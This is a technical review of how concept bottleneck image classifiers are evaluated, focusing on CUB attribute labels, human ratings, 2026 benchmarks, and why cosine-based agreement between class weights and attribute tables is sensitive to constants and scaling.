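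Most of the average gain came from rescaling the remaining weights, which makes the result harder to interpret. The reported accuracies appear to cover only photographs of the affected class. Larger positive weights tend to raise that class's score, so the model may predict "car" more often and classify more cars correctly even if the deleted concept wasn't hurting accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report no control in which they deleted an unrelated concept and rescaled the remaining weights.

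The user study is stronger evidence because it includes random deletion as a comparison. Deleting random concepts slightly lowered accuracy, while deleting the concepts users chose raised it by about ten percentage points. All 30 users raised the average accuracy across scenarios, and eight raised accuracy in every scenario. In at least one case, accuracy on the other classes barely fell. For the hybrid trained on cars in snow, accuracy on cars rose from 0.640 to 0.807, and accuracy over all five classes rose from 0.784 to 0.816. If the classes are equally large, the improvement on cars alone would raise overall accuracy by 0.033.

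The users had only the concept names to guide them, so their success suggests that some of the names fit what the concept scores measure. It also shows that these weights affect the output. But each user saw only ten positive weights for one class in each scenario, so the result doesn't cover the negative weights or the other four classes. A successful edit also doesn't show that the weights match human labels. Deleting "cat" improved the recognition of cars because the model had learned a weight for "cat" that no description of a car would justify.

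Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that weights may not reflect causal effects, which also applies here. Setting a concept's weight to zero removes one term from a sum, but removing the cat from the photograph could also change the scores of other concepts. They say that an estimate of the causal effect would have to account for such interactions, and they leave this to future work.

The editing results are also in some doubt. In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues confirmed that the post-hoc method preserves accuracy and does not need labelled concept data, but could not confirm the claim about global editing.

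Oikarinen and colleagues made smaller edits to their ImageNet model. They looked for mistakes where the concept scores seemed right but the weights were wrong. In one image, the model classified a hamper as a shopping basket. After a short investigation, they found that hampers more often have a woven construction, so they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for "hamper" and lowered it for "shopping basket". Five such edits changed ten weights, corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They reported only edits that helped, so we don't know how often such edits fail. For the hamper, they checked a weight against what people know about the class, and a comparison with an attribute table would do this for every weight.

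### Ratings by people

The evidence a rating provides depends on what the raters see. In the first of two surveys on their ImageNet model, Oikarinen and colleagues showed raters the ten images with the highest score for a concept and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well its name matched the images. The average rating was 3.91 for the 4,505 concepts, compared with 3.65 for an ordinary network's features with automatically chosen names. This survey tested the concept scores but not the class weights.

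In the second survey, raters compared two explanations of the same correct prediction, each listing the names of the five concepts that contributed most. About 65% of the answers favoured the label-free model over an ordinary network. Whether the label-free model had sparse or dense weights made little difference, which surprised the researchers. The five concepts often accounted for 60% to 70% of the decision in the sparse model but only a few percent in the dense one, and raters did not see these percentages. A list of concepts can therefore look reasonable while explaining almost none of the decision.

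Yang and colleagues' factuality ratings, in which people matched LaBo's top phrases for a class to photographs of that class, come closest to checking the weights. Their groundability ratings test the concept scores, because they use the ten images that CLIP ranks highest for a phrase. The factuality ratings in effect fill in a few entries of an attribute table after training. They can reveal a large weight on "black throat" for a white-throated bird, but they miss a zero weight on it for a black-throated bird.

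Ratings can also mislead if the names are wrong. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, re-examined a method that finds concepts in a network's features and then names them, and found that many of the concepts did not seem to match their names. Favourable ratings may also be weak evidence of practical value. According to *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people in earlier studies generally found concept explanations informative and easy to interpret, but most of these studies did not measure how well people and the model performed together.

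### Why the weights go unchecked

In January 2025, Aysel and colleagues criticized this way of validating explanations. They argued that methods such as the post-hoc model rely mainly on the class weights as a global explanation and support them with editing experiments, but that none of these experiments compares the weights with the human labels. They proposed a similarity score to make that comparison.

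The criticism fits the post-hoc paper well, because its bird concepts came from CUB's own attribute labels. It would be slightly too strong as a claim about the whole field, since Yang and colleagues did compare some large weights with human judgements.

Attribute labels are seldom used partly because few image collections have them. Of the collections on which Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested accuracy, only CUB has concept labels for all its training images. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *CBX-Bench* tests explanations of single images, consider it infeasible to label concepts at scale.

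That is a fair objection to labelling every concept in every image, but an attribute table needs only one entry per class and concept. Checking a sparse model takes even fewer entries. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights, and they paid raters five cents per task in their first survey. At that rate, one human judgement for each nonzero weight would cost about $1,700, before any fees. These judgements would test every link that a diagram of the weights could show, but they would not reveal concepts that the model wrongly ignores.

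Concepts from text have no ready-made table of labels, and Karadag and colleagues point out that methods with different vocabularies are hard to compare by counting the concepts they share. The problem is smaller within a single method, because a person can judge whether a species has "a red head" without a ready-made label, as the raters did for LaBo's phrases. On CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues report that their method found concepts similar to the labelled attributes.

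Checking may also seem unnecessary because the linear layer's arithmetic is visible. Oikarinen and colleagues call theirs "fully interpretable". The layer computes an exact weighted sum of concept scores, but a score may not measure what its name suggests. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a "curved beak" score that actually depends on cues to the species as a whole. Training then gives the score a weight that suits those cues, so it is misleading to read that weight as the importance of a curved beak.

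A better defence is that weights can be useful without matching the labels, because the classifier is trained to tell species apart rather than describe them. Aysel and colleagues accept part of this. They call their metrics sanity checks that do not directly measure an explanation's usefulness, and they note that the post-hoc method was meant to be efficient. But anyone who presents the weights as a description of what the model has learned about a class's appearance still has to show that the description is accurate.

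### Two benchmarks from 2026

Evaluation has since moved well beyond accuracy, but not towards comparing learned classifier weights with ground-truth attribute labels. CBM-Bench, published in November 2026, responds to the complaint that researchers still judge concept bottlenecks mostly by class and concept accuracy. It measures five other properties of models trained with concept labels.

| Property | What CBM-Bench measures |
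|---|---|
| Spatial grounding | Whether the evidence for a concept lies on the right part of the image, and whether the model notices when one attribute replaces another in a synthetic bird image |
| Information leakage | How much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the concept's human label does |
| Purity | Whether each labelled concept matches one predicted concept clearly better than any other |
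| Output completeness | How quickly accuracy falls or recovers as concepts are deleted or restored, starting with the most influential |
| Semantic coherence | Whether the image regions behind a concept look alike across photographs |

Alshami and colleagues tested six models on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, another dataset with labelled object parts. Their main finding is that models with high accuracy can still have serious faults. On CUB, five of the six models had a concept accuracy of at least 95%, but according to Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind an output, only 26% to 40% of the evidence for a concept lay on the correct part of the bird. Another such method gave 53% to 68%, so the figures depend on the method. In the synthetic images, the models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time. Models with yes-or-no concept outputs had almost no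 leakage and higher purity, but often classified less accurately.

None of the five properties measures agreement between the class weights and an attribute table. The benchmark does use human concept labels, but it compares them with the predicted concepts, not the weights. Output completeness comes closest to testing the weights, because it ranks concepts by how much the correct class's score changes without them, which in a linear model depends on the weight. But a model does well if it relies on a few concepts, whichever they are, so one with a weight of −3.0 on "black throat" for the redstart could do as well as one with a weight of 3.0. The separate set of four properties that CBM-Bench has for models without concept labels does not involve an attribute table either.

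CBX-Bench, published in August 2026, needs no attribute labels because it measures which explanations people prefer. Karadag and colleagues took 100 images each from CUB, Places365 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, and compared three concept bottleneck models in pairs, for a total of 900 comparisons. Three people, mostly students, judged each comparison. They saw the image, its true class, both predictions and up to five top concepts from each model, ranked by contribution. They could prefer either explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, and no two agreed on 12.1%.

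To extend the test to other models, Karadag and colleagues used five multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, to rate each explanation from 1 to 9, then added up the ratings. When most people preferred one explanation, the totals matched their preference 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. The match rose to 83.3% when people were unanimous. These percentages may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the scoring method that best matched the human answers among those they tried.

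The resulting rankings differ considerably from rankings by accuracy. Of the five models tested on the ImageNet images, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy, at 84.1%, but the lowest explanation score. Karadag and colleagues caution that a high rank does not prove that an explanation is fully faithful to the model. The judges see only concept names and contributions for a single image, so they can tell whether "black throat" suits a redstart, but not whether the score labeled "black throat" responds to throats. They also miss a weight with the wrong sign if it does not put its concept in the top five for that image.

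## How the attribute labels are made, and how reliable they are

An attribute table can reveal a weight with the wrong sign only if the table is correct. The CUB table comes from millions of quick judgements by people who were not bird experts, and researchers have condensed these judgements in two ways.

### From a photograph to 312 labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) found their photographs through a Flickr image search and kept about 60 for most species. They took their attribute vocabulary from a website that helps people identify birds. The vocabulary has 28 groups, each with several possible values; belly colour, for example, has 15. Counting every value as a separate yes-or-no label gives 312 attributes in total.

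Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, answered 28 questions about each photograph, one for each group of attributes. According to the dataset's documentation (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, on GitHub), the files record whether the worker thought each attribute was present in each photograph, how certain the worker was, and how long the answer took. Certainty has four levels, from "not observable" to "definitely". The 11,788 photographs have about 3.7 million labels in total.

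Only one worker judged each attribute in each photograph. For the positions of body parts, Wah and colleagues asked five workers per photograph and took the median, so one careless click on a beak hardly changes its recorded position. A careless answer about the beak's shape, however, is recorded unchanged. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than species names. Koh and colleagues add that some attributes are hard to tell apart. One worker may call a belly red while another calls it rufous (reddish brown).

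The certainty ratings may not identify the mistakes, because people can be confidently wrong. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) introduced CUB-S, a set of labels in which annotators express their uncertainty as probabilities. Many annotators consistently gave the values in a group probabilities whose total was too high. This is partly because a bird can have several colours, but according to the paper, annotators were probably also overconfident.

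### Two tables from the same answers

The dataset includes a table of continuous values, with a row for each of the 200 species and a column for each of the 312 attributes. Each value is the percentage of the time that a person thinks the species shows the attribute. With one answer per photograph, this is roughly the share of the species' photographs in which a worker saw the attribute.

Most concept bottleneck research uses a binary table that Koh and colleagues made from the same answers. They took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. For example, if workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, all crows are labelled "black wing". They then removed attributes present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, because a model would have too few examples to learn them from. This left 112 concepts.

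An invented species with 60 photographs shows how the tables differ. Its males have black throats, its females have grey throats, and both have reddish-brown bellies.

| Attribute | Photographs in which a worker saw it | Continuous table | Binary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| black throat | 33 | 55% | 1 |
| grey throat | 27 | 45% | 0 |
| red belly | 28 | 47% | 0 |
| rufous belly | 26 | 43% | 0 |

In the binary table, every female is labeled as having a black throat. The belly is labeled neither red nor rufous because 54 of the 60 workers split their votes between the two, and neither color got a majority. The labels can also depend on which photographs are in the collection. If an attribute is visible in 45% of all photographs of a species, it will be visible in more than half of a random sample of 60 almost one time in five.

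The vote does remove many isolated mistakes, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that it improves performance because the original labels are so noisy. The same paper warns that the vote can make models less fair. The 10-species rule also excludes any attribute that only one species has, even though such an attribute would identify that species perfectly.

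Either table can serve as V, the attribute table. Aysel and colleagues use 112 concepts and describe CUB's concept labels as binary, so they probably used the version from Koh and colleagues. In that version, a concept that workers saw in 45% of a species' photographs gets the same label as one they never saw.

### How many concepts are present

Most entries in the binary table are zeros. The share of ones is the chance level for later comparisons. If a fifth of the entries are ones, concepts picked at random for an explanation will match the species a fifth of the time.

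Koh and colleagues report about one present label for every nine absent labels for the average concept. If every concept had this ratio, 10% of the labels would be "present". If the figure is instead an average of each concept's number of absent labels per present label, the true share must be higher, because rare concepts raise that average. For example, a concept present in half of the species has a ratio of 1 to 1, and a concept present in 5.6% of them has a ratio of 1 to 17. The average ratio of these two concepts is 1 to 9, but their average share of present labels is 28%.

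A species will seldom have more than one value that wins a majority in each of the 28 groups, which gives a rough upper limit of 28 values out of 112, or 25%. The chance level for the 112 concepts is therefore probably between 10% and 25%. Two individual photographs in *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) are consistent with this estimate. Workers marked 28 and 30 of the original 312 attributes for the birds shown, or about one per group.

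High agreement with the labels can be weak evidence that a model detects the concepts, because so many of the labels are zero. A model that marked all 112 concepts absent for every bird would be right 75% to 90% of the time. Panousis and Marcos compared models that select a few concepts for each image, using all 312 attributes. One model based on CLIP matched 87.2% of the labels, and a similar model trained on the attribute labels matched 90.1%. But only 19.6% of the concepts the first model selected were labelled present, compared with 52.7% for the second.

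### How often the table and the photographs disagree

Saralajew and colleagues compared the binary table with the workers' original answers for the same 112 concepts. The two agree on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. Doubtful answers explain little of the disagreement, because agreement rose only to 84% when the researchers kept just the answers with the highest certainty, about 55% of the pairs.

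Because of the many zeros, 82% is less impressive than it sounds. In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker saw the concept but the table has a zero. That is about 11.5 of every 100 pairs, while the opposite happens in 6.5. If we assume that 20% of the table's entries are ones, 100 typical pairs break down like this:

| | Table has a 1 | Table has a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker saw the concept | 13.5 | 11.5 |
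| Worker did not see it | 6.5 | 68.5 |

A table of all zeros would agree with the workers on 75 of the 100 pairs. Workers saw the concept in the other 25, but the real table has a 1 for only 13.5 of these, or 54%, so it omits a large part of what people reported seeing in individual photographs. The 54% would be about 43% or 62% if the table's share of ones were 15% or 25% instead.

Saralajew and colleagues give three causes for the disagreement:

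- **Hidden parts.** A bird's legs may be behind a branch or outside the picture, but the table still gives the photograph the species' usual leg colour. Workers often could not see details of the wings and tail, and agreement is lower for these than for overall colour and size. Koh and colleagues dealt with this problem only at test time. When they corrected a model's concept scores by hand, they set every concept that was not visible to zero, whatever the table said. During training, the model still had to predict the colour of legs that it could not see.

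- **Variation within a species.** Males, females and young birds can look very different, and the vote gives them all the majority's labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions but consider the approximation mostly accurate for CUB. Saralajew and colleagues link the more common kind of disagreement, in which the worker saw a concept that the table leaves out, to this cut-off at half of the photographs.

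- **Annotator error.** In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker nevertheless marked properties of the body and tail. Since nobody else answered the same questions, the data contain no second opinion to correct such a mistake.

The three causes affect a comparison with class weights differently. When a leg is hidden, the table is wrong about the photograph but not about the species. Class weights also describe a whole species, so this matters little as long as most photographs show the legs. Variation within a species is more serious, because no single yes or no is right for both sexes. The continuous table handles this better, although its entry also depends on how many photographs of each sex are in the collection.

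Random errors largely cancel out over 60 photographs. The models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the workers' individual answers provide some evidence of this. Two of the three agreed with the binary table on 84% of pairs, slightly more than the 82% for the answers themselves. Shared errors do not cancel out, so if most workers call a rufous belly red, the vote makes red the official label.

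### What the labels can and cannot identify

The individual answers also predict the species poorly. Using them, Saralajew and colleagues reached 37.5% accuracy with a small neural network and slightly less with logistic regression and decision trees. Accuracy fell considerably when they used only the most certain answers, because the doubtful answers also contain information.

This test omits the binary table because each species has its own combination of 112 zeros and ones, which a classifier could use to look up the species. A classifier using the same concepts can therefore identify every bird when the labels describe the species, but only about three in eight when they describe the photograph.

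The lookup also works in the other direction, so a model that recognizes the species can fill in all 112 labels without detecting any of the concepts. The models of Koh and colleagues predicted about 97% of the concept labels correctly, while a model that reported exactly what the workers saw would get only about 82% right. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score far above this level only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

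*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38,400 synthetic pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one property changed. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, a concept bottleneck model returned exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. Models trained on labels for individual photographs also failed to detect the changed properties reliably, so the majority vote cannot be the only cause.

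### Animals, scenes and faces

Three other image collections often appear in research on concepts, but their labels have different meanings.

| Dataset | Classes | Attributes | Labels describe | Attributes that are hard to judge from a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 bird species | 312 | Each photograph | Few |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 50 animals | 85 | Each class | "fierce", "solitary" |
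| SUN | About 700 kinds of scene | 102 | Each photograph | "stressful", "research" |
| CelebA | No fixed classes | 40 | Each photograph | "beautiful" |

Animals with Attributes 2 comes closest to a ready-made attribute table. As *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains, its labels apply to whole classes, so if an animal has the label "plains", even a photograph of it in a zoo has that label. Without labels for individual photographs, nobody can repeat the check that Saralajew and colleagues made on CUB. Some of the attributes also describe behaviour rather than appearance. A weight on "solitary" might agree with the table, but the model must have based its score on something else in the picture.

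*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the concepts of both CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 as expert-defined. That is a fair description of CUB's vocabulary, but crowd workers made the dataset's labels.

SUN has labels for each of its 14,340 photographs, so researchers can calculate how often each scene class shows an attribute. But each class has only about 20 photographs, which means a single label changes this frequency by about five percentage points, compared with less than two in CUB.

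CelebA contains faces, and researchers usually use one of its attributes as the class. *CUBIC* (2025), for example, uses hats and eyeglasses. It keeps only half of the 40 attributes, favouring objective ones such as wearing a hat over ones such as being beautiful or having a big nose. An attribute table for the class "wearing eyeglasses" would list how many people with eyeglasses also wear hats. This describes who is in the photographs rather than what eyeglasses look like, so a good classifier need not match it.

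### What an entry means

An entry of 1 in the attribute table means that people usually see the property in photographs of the class, not that the property distinguishes the class from others or that a model should rely on it. The CUB vocabulary came from an identification website, so its attributes are useful for telling birds apart in general, but any one of them may be useless for a particular species.

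Black eyes are the clearest example. *DiConStruct* (2024) reports how often several attributes occur in CUB photographs of warblers and of other birds. These figures imply that about 13% of the photographs show warblers. The last column gives the chance that a photograph shows a warbler, given only that the bird has the attribute.

| Attribute | Warblers | Other birds | Chance of a warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
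| Black eye | 92% | 83% | 14% |
| Perching-like shape | 77% | 45% | 20% |
| All-purpose bill | 73% | 34% | 24% |
| Black nape | 19% | 28% | 9% |

Of these four attributes, a black eye is the most common among warblers and the least useful for recognizing them. It raises the chance that a bird is a warbler by only one percentage point, while an all-purpose bill nearly doubles that chance. A table entry of 1 for "black eye" would therefore be correct for a typical warbler, but a classifier could work without the concept with almost no loss of accuracy.

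Even a distinctive property may deserve little weight if the model cannot detect it reliably. For example, a species might have unusual yellow legs that are hidden by grass in most photographs. The table might have a 1 for "yellow leg", and a birdwatcher would look for it, but a classifier trained on these photographs may do better by relying on the head.

The absence of a property can also be informative. If a bird does not have a black eye, the chance that it is a warbler falls from 13% to about 7%, a much larger change than a black eye produces. Black is the only eye colour in the list of CUB concepts in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), so a model can use a species' red eyes only through a low score for "black eye".

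## How to measure agreement between weights and labels

Aysel and colleagues compare whole rows or columns of the two tables to see whether the weights are large where the labels are large. Comparing single entries does not work because class weights and labels differ in meaning and scale. For example, if the redstart has a label of 1 for "black throat" and a weight of 3.0, the difference of 2.0 does not show that the model is wrong. Doubling every weight and bias would change this difference to 5.0 without changing which class the model ranks first for any photograph.

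### The three forms of CGIM

Their concept global importance metric (CGIM) measures the similarity of two lists of numbers, a and b, by their cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√(Σ a_i²) × √(Σ b_i²))

The cosine is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, −1 when it is a negative multiple, and 0 when the products a_i b_i add up to zero. In the invented bird example, the redstart's weights for black throat, orange wing, white belly and striped breast are 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and its labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The products add up to 5.5, the two square roots are 3.77 and 1.73, and the cosine is 0.84. If the weight for black throat were −3.0 instead, the cosine would be −0.08.

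Comparing a row of θ with the same row of V gives a per-concept value, which measures agreement for one concept across all classes. Comparing a column of θ with the same column of V gives a per-class value, which measures agreement for one class across all concepts. The bird model has 112 per-concept values and 200 per-class values.

Aysel and colleagues define three forms of CGIM, which differ in what they compare with the labels. One uses the weights θ_jk. Another uses ū_jk, the average score of concept j over the test photographs of class k that the model classifies correctly. The third multiplies the weight by this average. Since the weight is the same for every photograph, the product θ_jk ū_jk is the concept's average contribution to the class score.

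| Compared with V | Question per concept (row j) | Question per class (column k) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights θ_jk | Does the concept count most towards the species that show it? | Do the species' weights resemble its description? |
| Average scores ū_jk | Does the model detect the concept most strongly in the species that show it? | Are the strongest detections in photographs of the species the properties people see there? |
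| Average contributions θ_jk ū_jk | Does the concept add most to the scores of the species that show it? | Do the concepts that usually raise the species' score belong to its description? |

Only the weights form tests the class weights alone. The scores form leaves them out, so a weight of −3.0 for "black throat" would barely affect it. The scores form also excludes photographs that the model misclassified, about two in five for the post-hoc bird model. The photographs it keeps probably have more typical concept scores.

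The contributions form can penalize a classifier for correctly using the absence of an attribute as evidence. Suppose "white throat" has a weight of −2 for the redstart and an average score of −1. The lack of a white throat then adds 2 to the redstart's score, but the label for "white throat" is 0, so this large positive contribution worsens the match.

Labels of 0 cause a similar problem in the weights form. A weight whose label is 0 adds nothing to the numerator of the cosine, but its square still counts in the denominator, so the cosine depends on the weight's size but not its sign. For example, the redstart's weight for "striped breast" is −1.0, and its cosine is 0.84. If the weight were +1.0, the classifier would wrongly count a striped breast as evidence for a redstart, but the cosine would still be 0.84. If the weight were 0, the cosine would rise to 0.87. Most entries in the bird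 table are zeros, so this problem affects most of the weights.

Aysel and colleagues expect values close to 1 if the weights are meaningful. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) lists CGIM among the measures for concept bottleneck models and says a low or negative value may mean the model relies on concepts that miss what people consider essential. But the cosine can also be low for reasons unrelated to how the model classifies birds.

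### Checking the top concepts

For a single photograph, the concept existence metric takes the l concepts most important for the predicted class and gives the share that the labels mark as present. For the American redstart photograph mentioned earlier, the top five concepts were, in order, "white throat", "white back", "plain head", "black throat" and "mainly white". The labels mark only "plain head" and "black throat" as present, so the metric is 0 for l = 1, one third for l = 3 and two fifths for l = 5. A model's result is the average over many photographs.

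Aysel and colleagues use three rankings:

- **By weight θ_jk.** Every photograph that the model assigns to a species gets the same list, so this ranking tests the model's general picture of the species.
- **By score u_j.** The list contains the concepts that the model detects most strongly, whether or not they matter for the predicted class.
- **By contribution θ_jk u_j.** The list contains the concepts that did most to produce the answer. Aysel and colleagues base their argument on this ranking.

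When the model misidentifies a bird, the ranking uses the weights and contributions for the wrong species, while the labels describe the right one. Even a model with perfect weights would then get a poor result. Using only the photographs that the model classified correctly gives a better test of the weights.

A concept can also be listed because its absence counted in favour of the species, and the metric counts this as a failure. Aysel and colleagues say they rank concepts by the "magnitude" of their contributions. If this means absolute value, the list can even include concepts that count against the predicted class.

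The metric needs far fewer labels than a full attribute table because a person only checks the top few concepts in each list. But it cannot show that the model does not use a concept it should.

### A constant that changes the cosine but no prediction

Adding the same constant c to concept j's weight for every class raises each class score by c u_j. In the softmax function, this multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division by the total. The class probabilities therefore stay the same for every photograph.

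Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) point out in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* that the weights of such a classifier are ambiguous in this way. The consequences for CGIM below are derived from the formulas and are not published findings.

Suppose the first two of four classes show a concept, so its row in V is (1, 1, 0, 0), and its weights are (2, 1, −1, −2). The table shows the effect of a constant of 3 or −3. Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each list's average from its entries.

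| Weights | Cosine with (1, 1, 0, 0) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1, −2) | 3 / (√10 × √2) = 0.67 | 0.95 |
| (5, 4, 2, 1) | 9 / (√46 × √2) = 0.94 | 0.95 |
| (−1, −2, −4, −5) | −3 / (√46 × √2) = −0.31 | 0.95 |

These are three descriptions of the same classifier, but judged by cosine, the agreement would be fair, excellent or negative, depending on a constant that doesn't affect any prediction. Other constants can move the cosine anywhere between −0.71 and 0.97. Pearson correlation stays at 0.95 because it subtracts the average, which also removes the constant.

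The per-class values are even easier to change, because each concept can have its own constant. In the bird example, suppose we lower all three species' weights by 2.0 for "black throat" and 1.0 for "orange wing", and raise them by 0.5 for "white belly" and 1.0 for "striped breast". The redstart's weights become 1, 1, 1 and 0, which match its labels exactly, so its cosine rises from 0.84 to 1. All three class scores for the example photograph fall by 0.75, so the probabilities do not change. The same method can make any species' weights match its labels in any softmax model, though generally for only one species at a time.

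Subtracting each concept's average over all classes from its row before comparing columns solves the per-class problem. Pearson correlation does not, because it subtracts one average from the whole column, while the constants differ between concepts. After the rows are centred, a weight measures how much more the concept counts towards this species than towards the average one. The redstart's centred weights are about 3.0, 1.8, −0.2 and −1.3. "White belly" is now slightly negative because it counts much more towards the gull.

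The labels need centring too, so that they show how each species differs from the others. Suppose that only the redstart has a black throat and orange wings, both the redstart and the gull have white bellies, and only the warbler has a striped breast. The redstart's centred labels for these four attributes, in that order, are then about 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33. Their cosine with the centred weights is 0.91, whatever the choice of constants.

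A similar weakness appears in research on single neurons. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared ways of measuring how well a text description fits the images that activate a neuron in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Cosine similarity did well in their main tests, but they were wary of relying on it because it was very sensitive to the neuron's average activation.

### A ceiling for common concepts

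In practice, the penalty on large weights usually determines the constant. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. Adding a constant to a concept's weights does not change how well the model fits the photographs, so the best constant is the one that minimizes the penalty. Friedman and colleagues show that this happens when the weights average zero, so after training each concept's weights add up to zero over the classes.

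This limits the per-concept cosine, though the limit is again a derivation and not a published result. Let p be the share of the K classes that show the concept, and r the Pearson correlation between the concept's weights and its labels.

1. The labels contain pK ones, so the square root of their sum of squares is √(pK).
2. Subtracting the average p from every label does not change the top of the cosine, because the weights add up to zero.
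3. The centred labels have a sum of squares of Kp(1 − p). The top of the cosine is therefore r × √(Σ θ_jk²) × √(Kp(1 − p)).
4. Dividing by √(Σ θ_jk²) × √(pK) leaves cos = r × √(1 − p).

Since r cannot exceed 1, the cosine cannot exceed √(1 − p). In the example with four classes, p is 0.5 and r is 0.95, so the cosine is 0.95 × 0.71 = 0.67, as in the table. For a concept present in 90% of the classes, perfect agreement gives a cosine of only 0.32. A cosine of 0.30 would therefore be an excellent result for this concept but a mediocre one for a concept present in 10% of the classes.

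An absolute-value penalty centres each concept's weights on their median instead of their average, as Friedman and colleagues show, so at most half of a concept's weights can be positive after training. If no more than half of the classes show the concept, this does not prevent a perfect match. If more than half do, the best possible weights are equal and positive for half of the classes, all of which show the concept, and zero for the rest. Their cosine with the labels is √(1/(2p)).

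| Share of classes that show the concept | Highest cosine, squared penalty | Highest cosine, absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.75 |

For a mixed penalty, the centre lies between the average and the median. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a penalty based almost entirely on absolute values, so the right-hand column would be closer to their case. But they fitted the weights with scikit-learn's SGDClassifier, which trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class instead of a single softmax. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but it affects how well the separate classifiers fit, so neither ceiling strictly applies. Aysel and colleagues trained their version with the usual softmax loss, and the ceiling for that version depends on the penalty.

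Without a penalty, the starting weights can determine the constant. In plain gradient descent on the softmax loss, the changes to a concept's weights sum to zero across the classes at every step. If all the weights start at zero, their sum stays at zero and the square-root ceiling applies. If they start at random values, the sum keeps its random starting value, which affects every cosine.

### Rescaling a concept's score

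Expressing a concept's score as a percentage makes its weights 100 times smaller but changes no prediction. The per-concept cosine also stays the same, because the whole row shrinks by the same factor. The per-class cosine can change, because each class's column contains only one of the rescaled weights. For example, rescaling "black throat" changes the redstart's weights to 0.03, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and lowers their cosine with the labels from 0.84 to 0.64.

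Published formulas for the post-hoc model scale the concept score differently. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide by the squared length of the concept activation vector, while Aysel and colleagues use the plain product z · c_j. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction halves the score under the first formula and doubles it under the second. A concept's rank by score and its influence on a per-class cosine therefore depend partly on a length that is unrelated to the birds.

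The data do not determine a correct length for a concept vector. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) studies when a method can recover the true concepts behind a set of images without using labels. A method that meets the paper's definition of success can still return the concepts in a different order and at different scales.

The zero point of a concept's scores can also be arbitrary. Adding a constant d to every score for concept j changes the score of class k by θ_jk d, which adjusting that class's bias can cancel. The table shows which forms of CGIM each harmless change affects.

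| Change with no effect on predictions | Weights form | Scores form | Contributions form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to a concept's weights for every class | Both directions change | No change | Both directions change |
| Add a constant to a concept's scores and adjust the biases | No change | Both directions change | Both directions change |
| Multiply a concept's scores and divide its weights by the same positive number | Only per-class values change | Only per-class values change | No change |

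Every form is affected by at least one of the three changes. For the weights form, the solution is to put all concept scores on a common scale before fitting the classifier, as De Santis and colleagues do, and then to centre each concept's weights and labels over the classes. Rescaling the scores after training also makes the weights comparable, but by then the penalty will have reduced the influence of concepts with small scores more, because they need larger weights to have the same influence.

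Cosine similarity is also disputed outside concept models. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that represent objects as lists of learned numbers. They showed mathematically that the cosines between these lists can be arbitrary in some models, while in others the penalty implicitly controls them. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts that the problem is real but limits it to cases where training and evaluation use different measures, and says that giving every list a length of 1 removes it. This would not solve CGIM's problem with added constants, because the cosine already ignores length. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) offers advice that fits CGIM better, which is to use quantities that stay the same when a model's internal numbers change in ways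 that preserve their information.

### Other measures of agreement

Several standard measures meet this requirement when they compare a concept's weights with its labels across classes:

- **Pearson correlation** uses the sizes of the weights but ignores their average and scale.
- **Spearman correlation** replaces the weights and labels with their ranks and then calculates the Pearson correlation.
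- **Precision among the top weights** is the share of the classes with the largest weights that show the concept. In the per-class direction, it is the share of a class's top-weighted concepts that belong to its description.
- **Area under the ROC curve** is the probability that a randomly chosen class that shows the concept has a larger weight than a randomly chosen class that does not, with ties counting as half. A random ordering gives 0.5 on average.

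A simpler option is sign agreement, the share of weights that are positive where the label is 1 and negative where it is 0. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change it, but adding a constant can.

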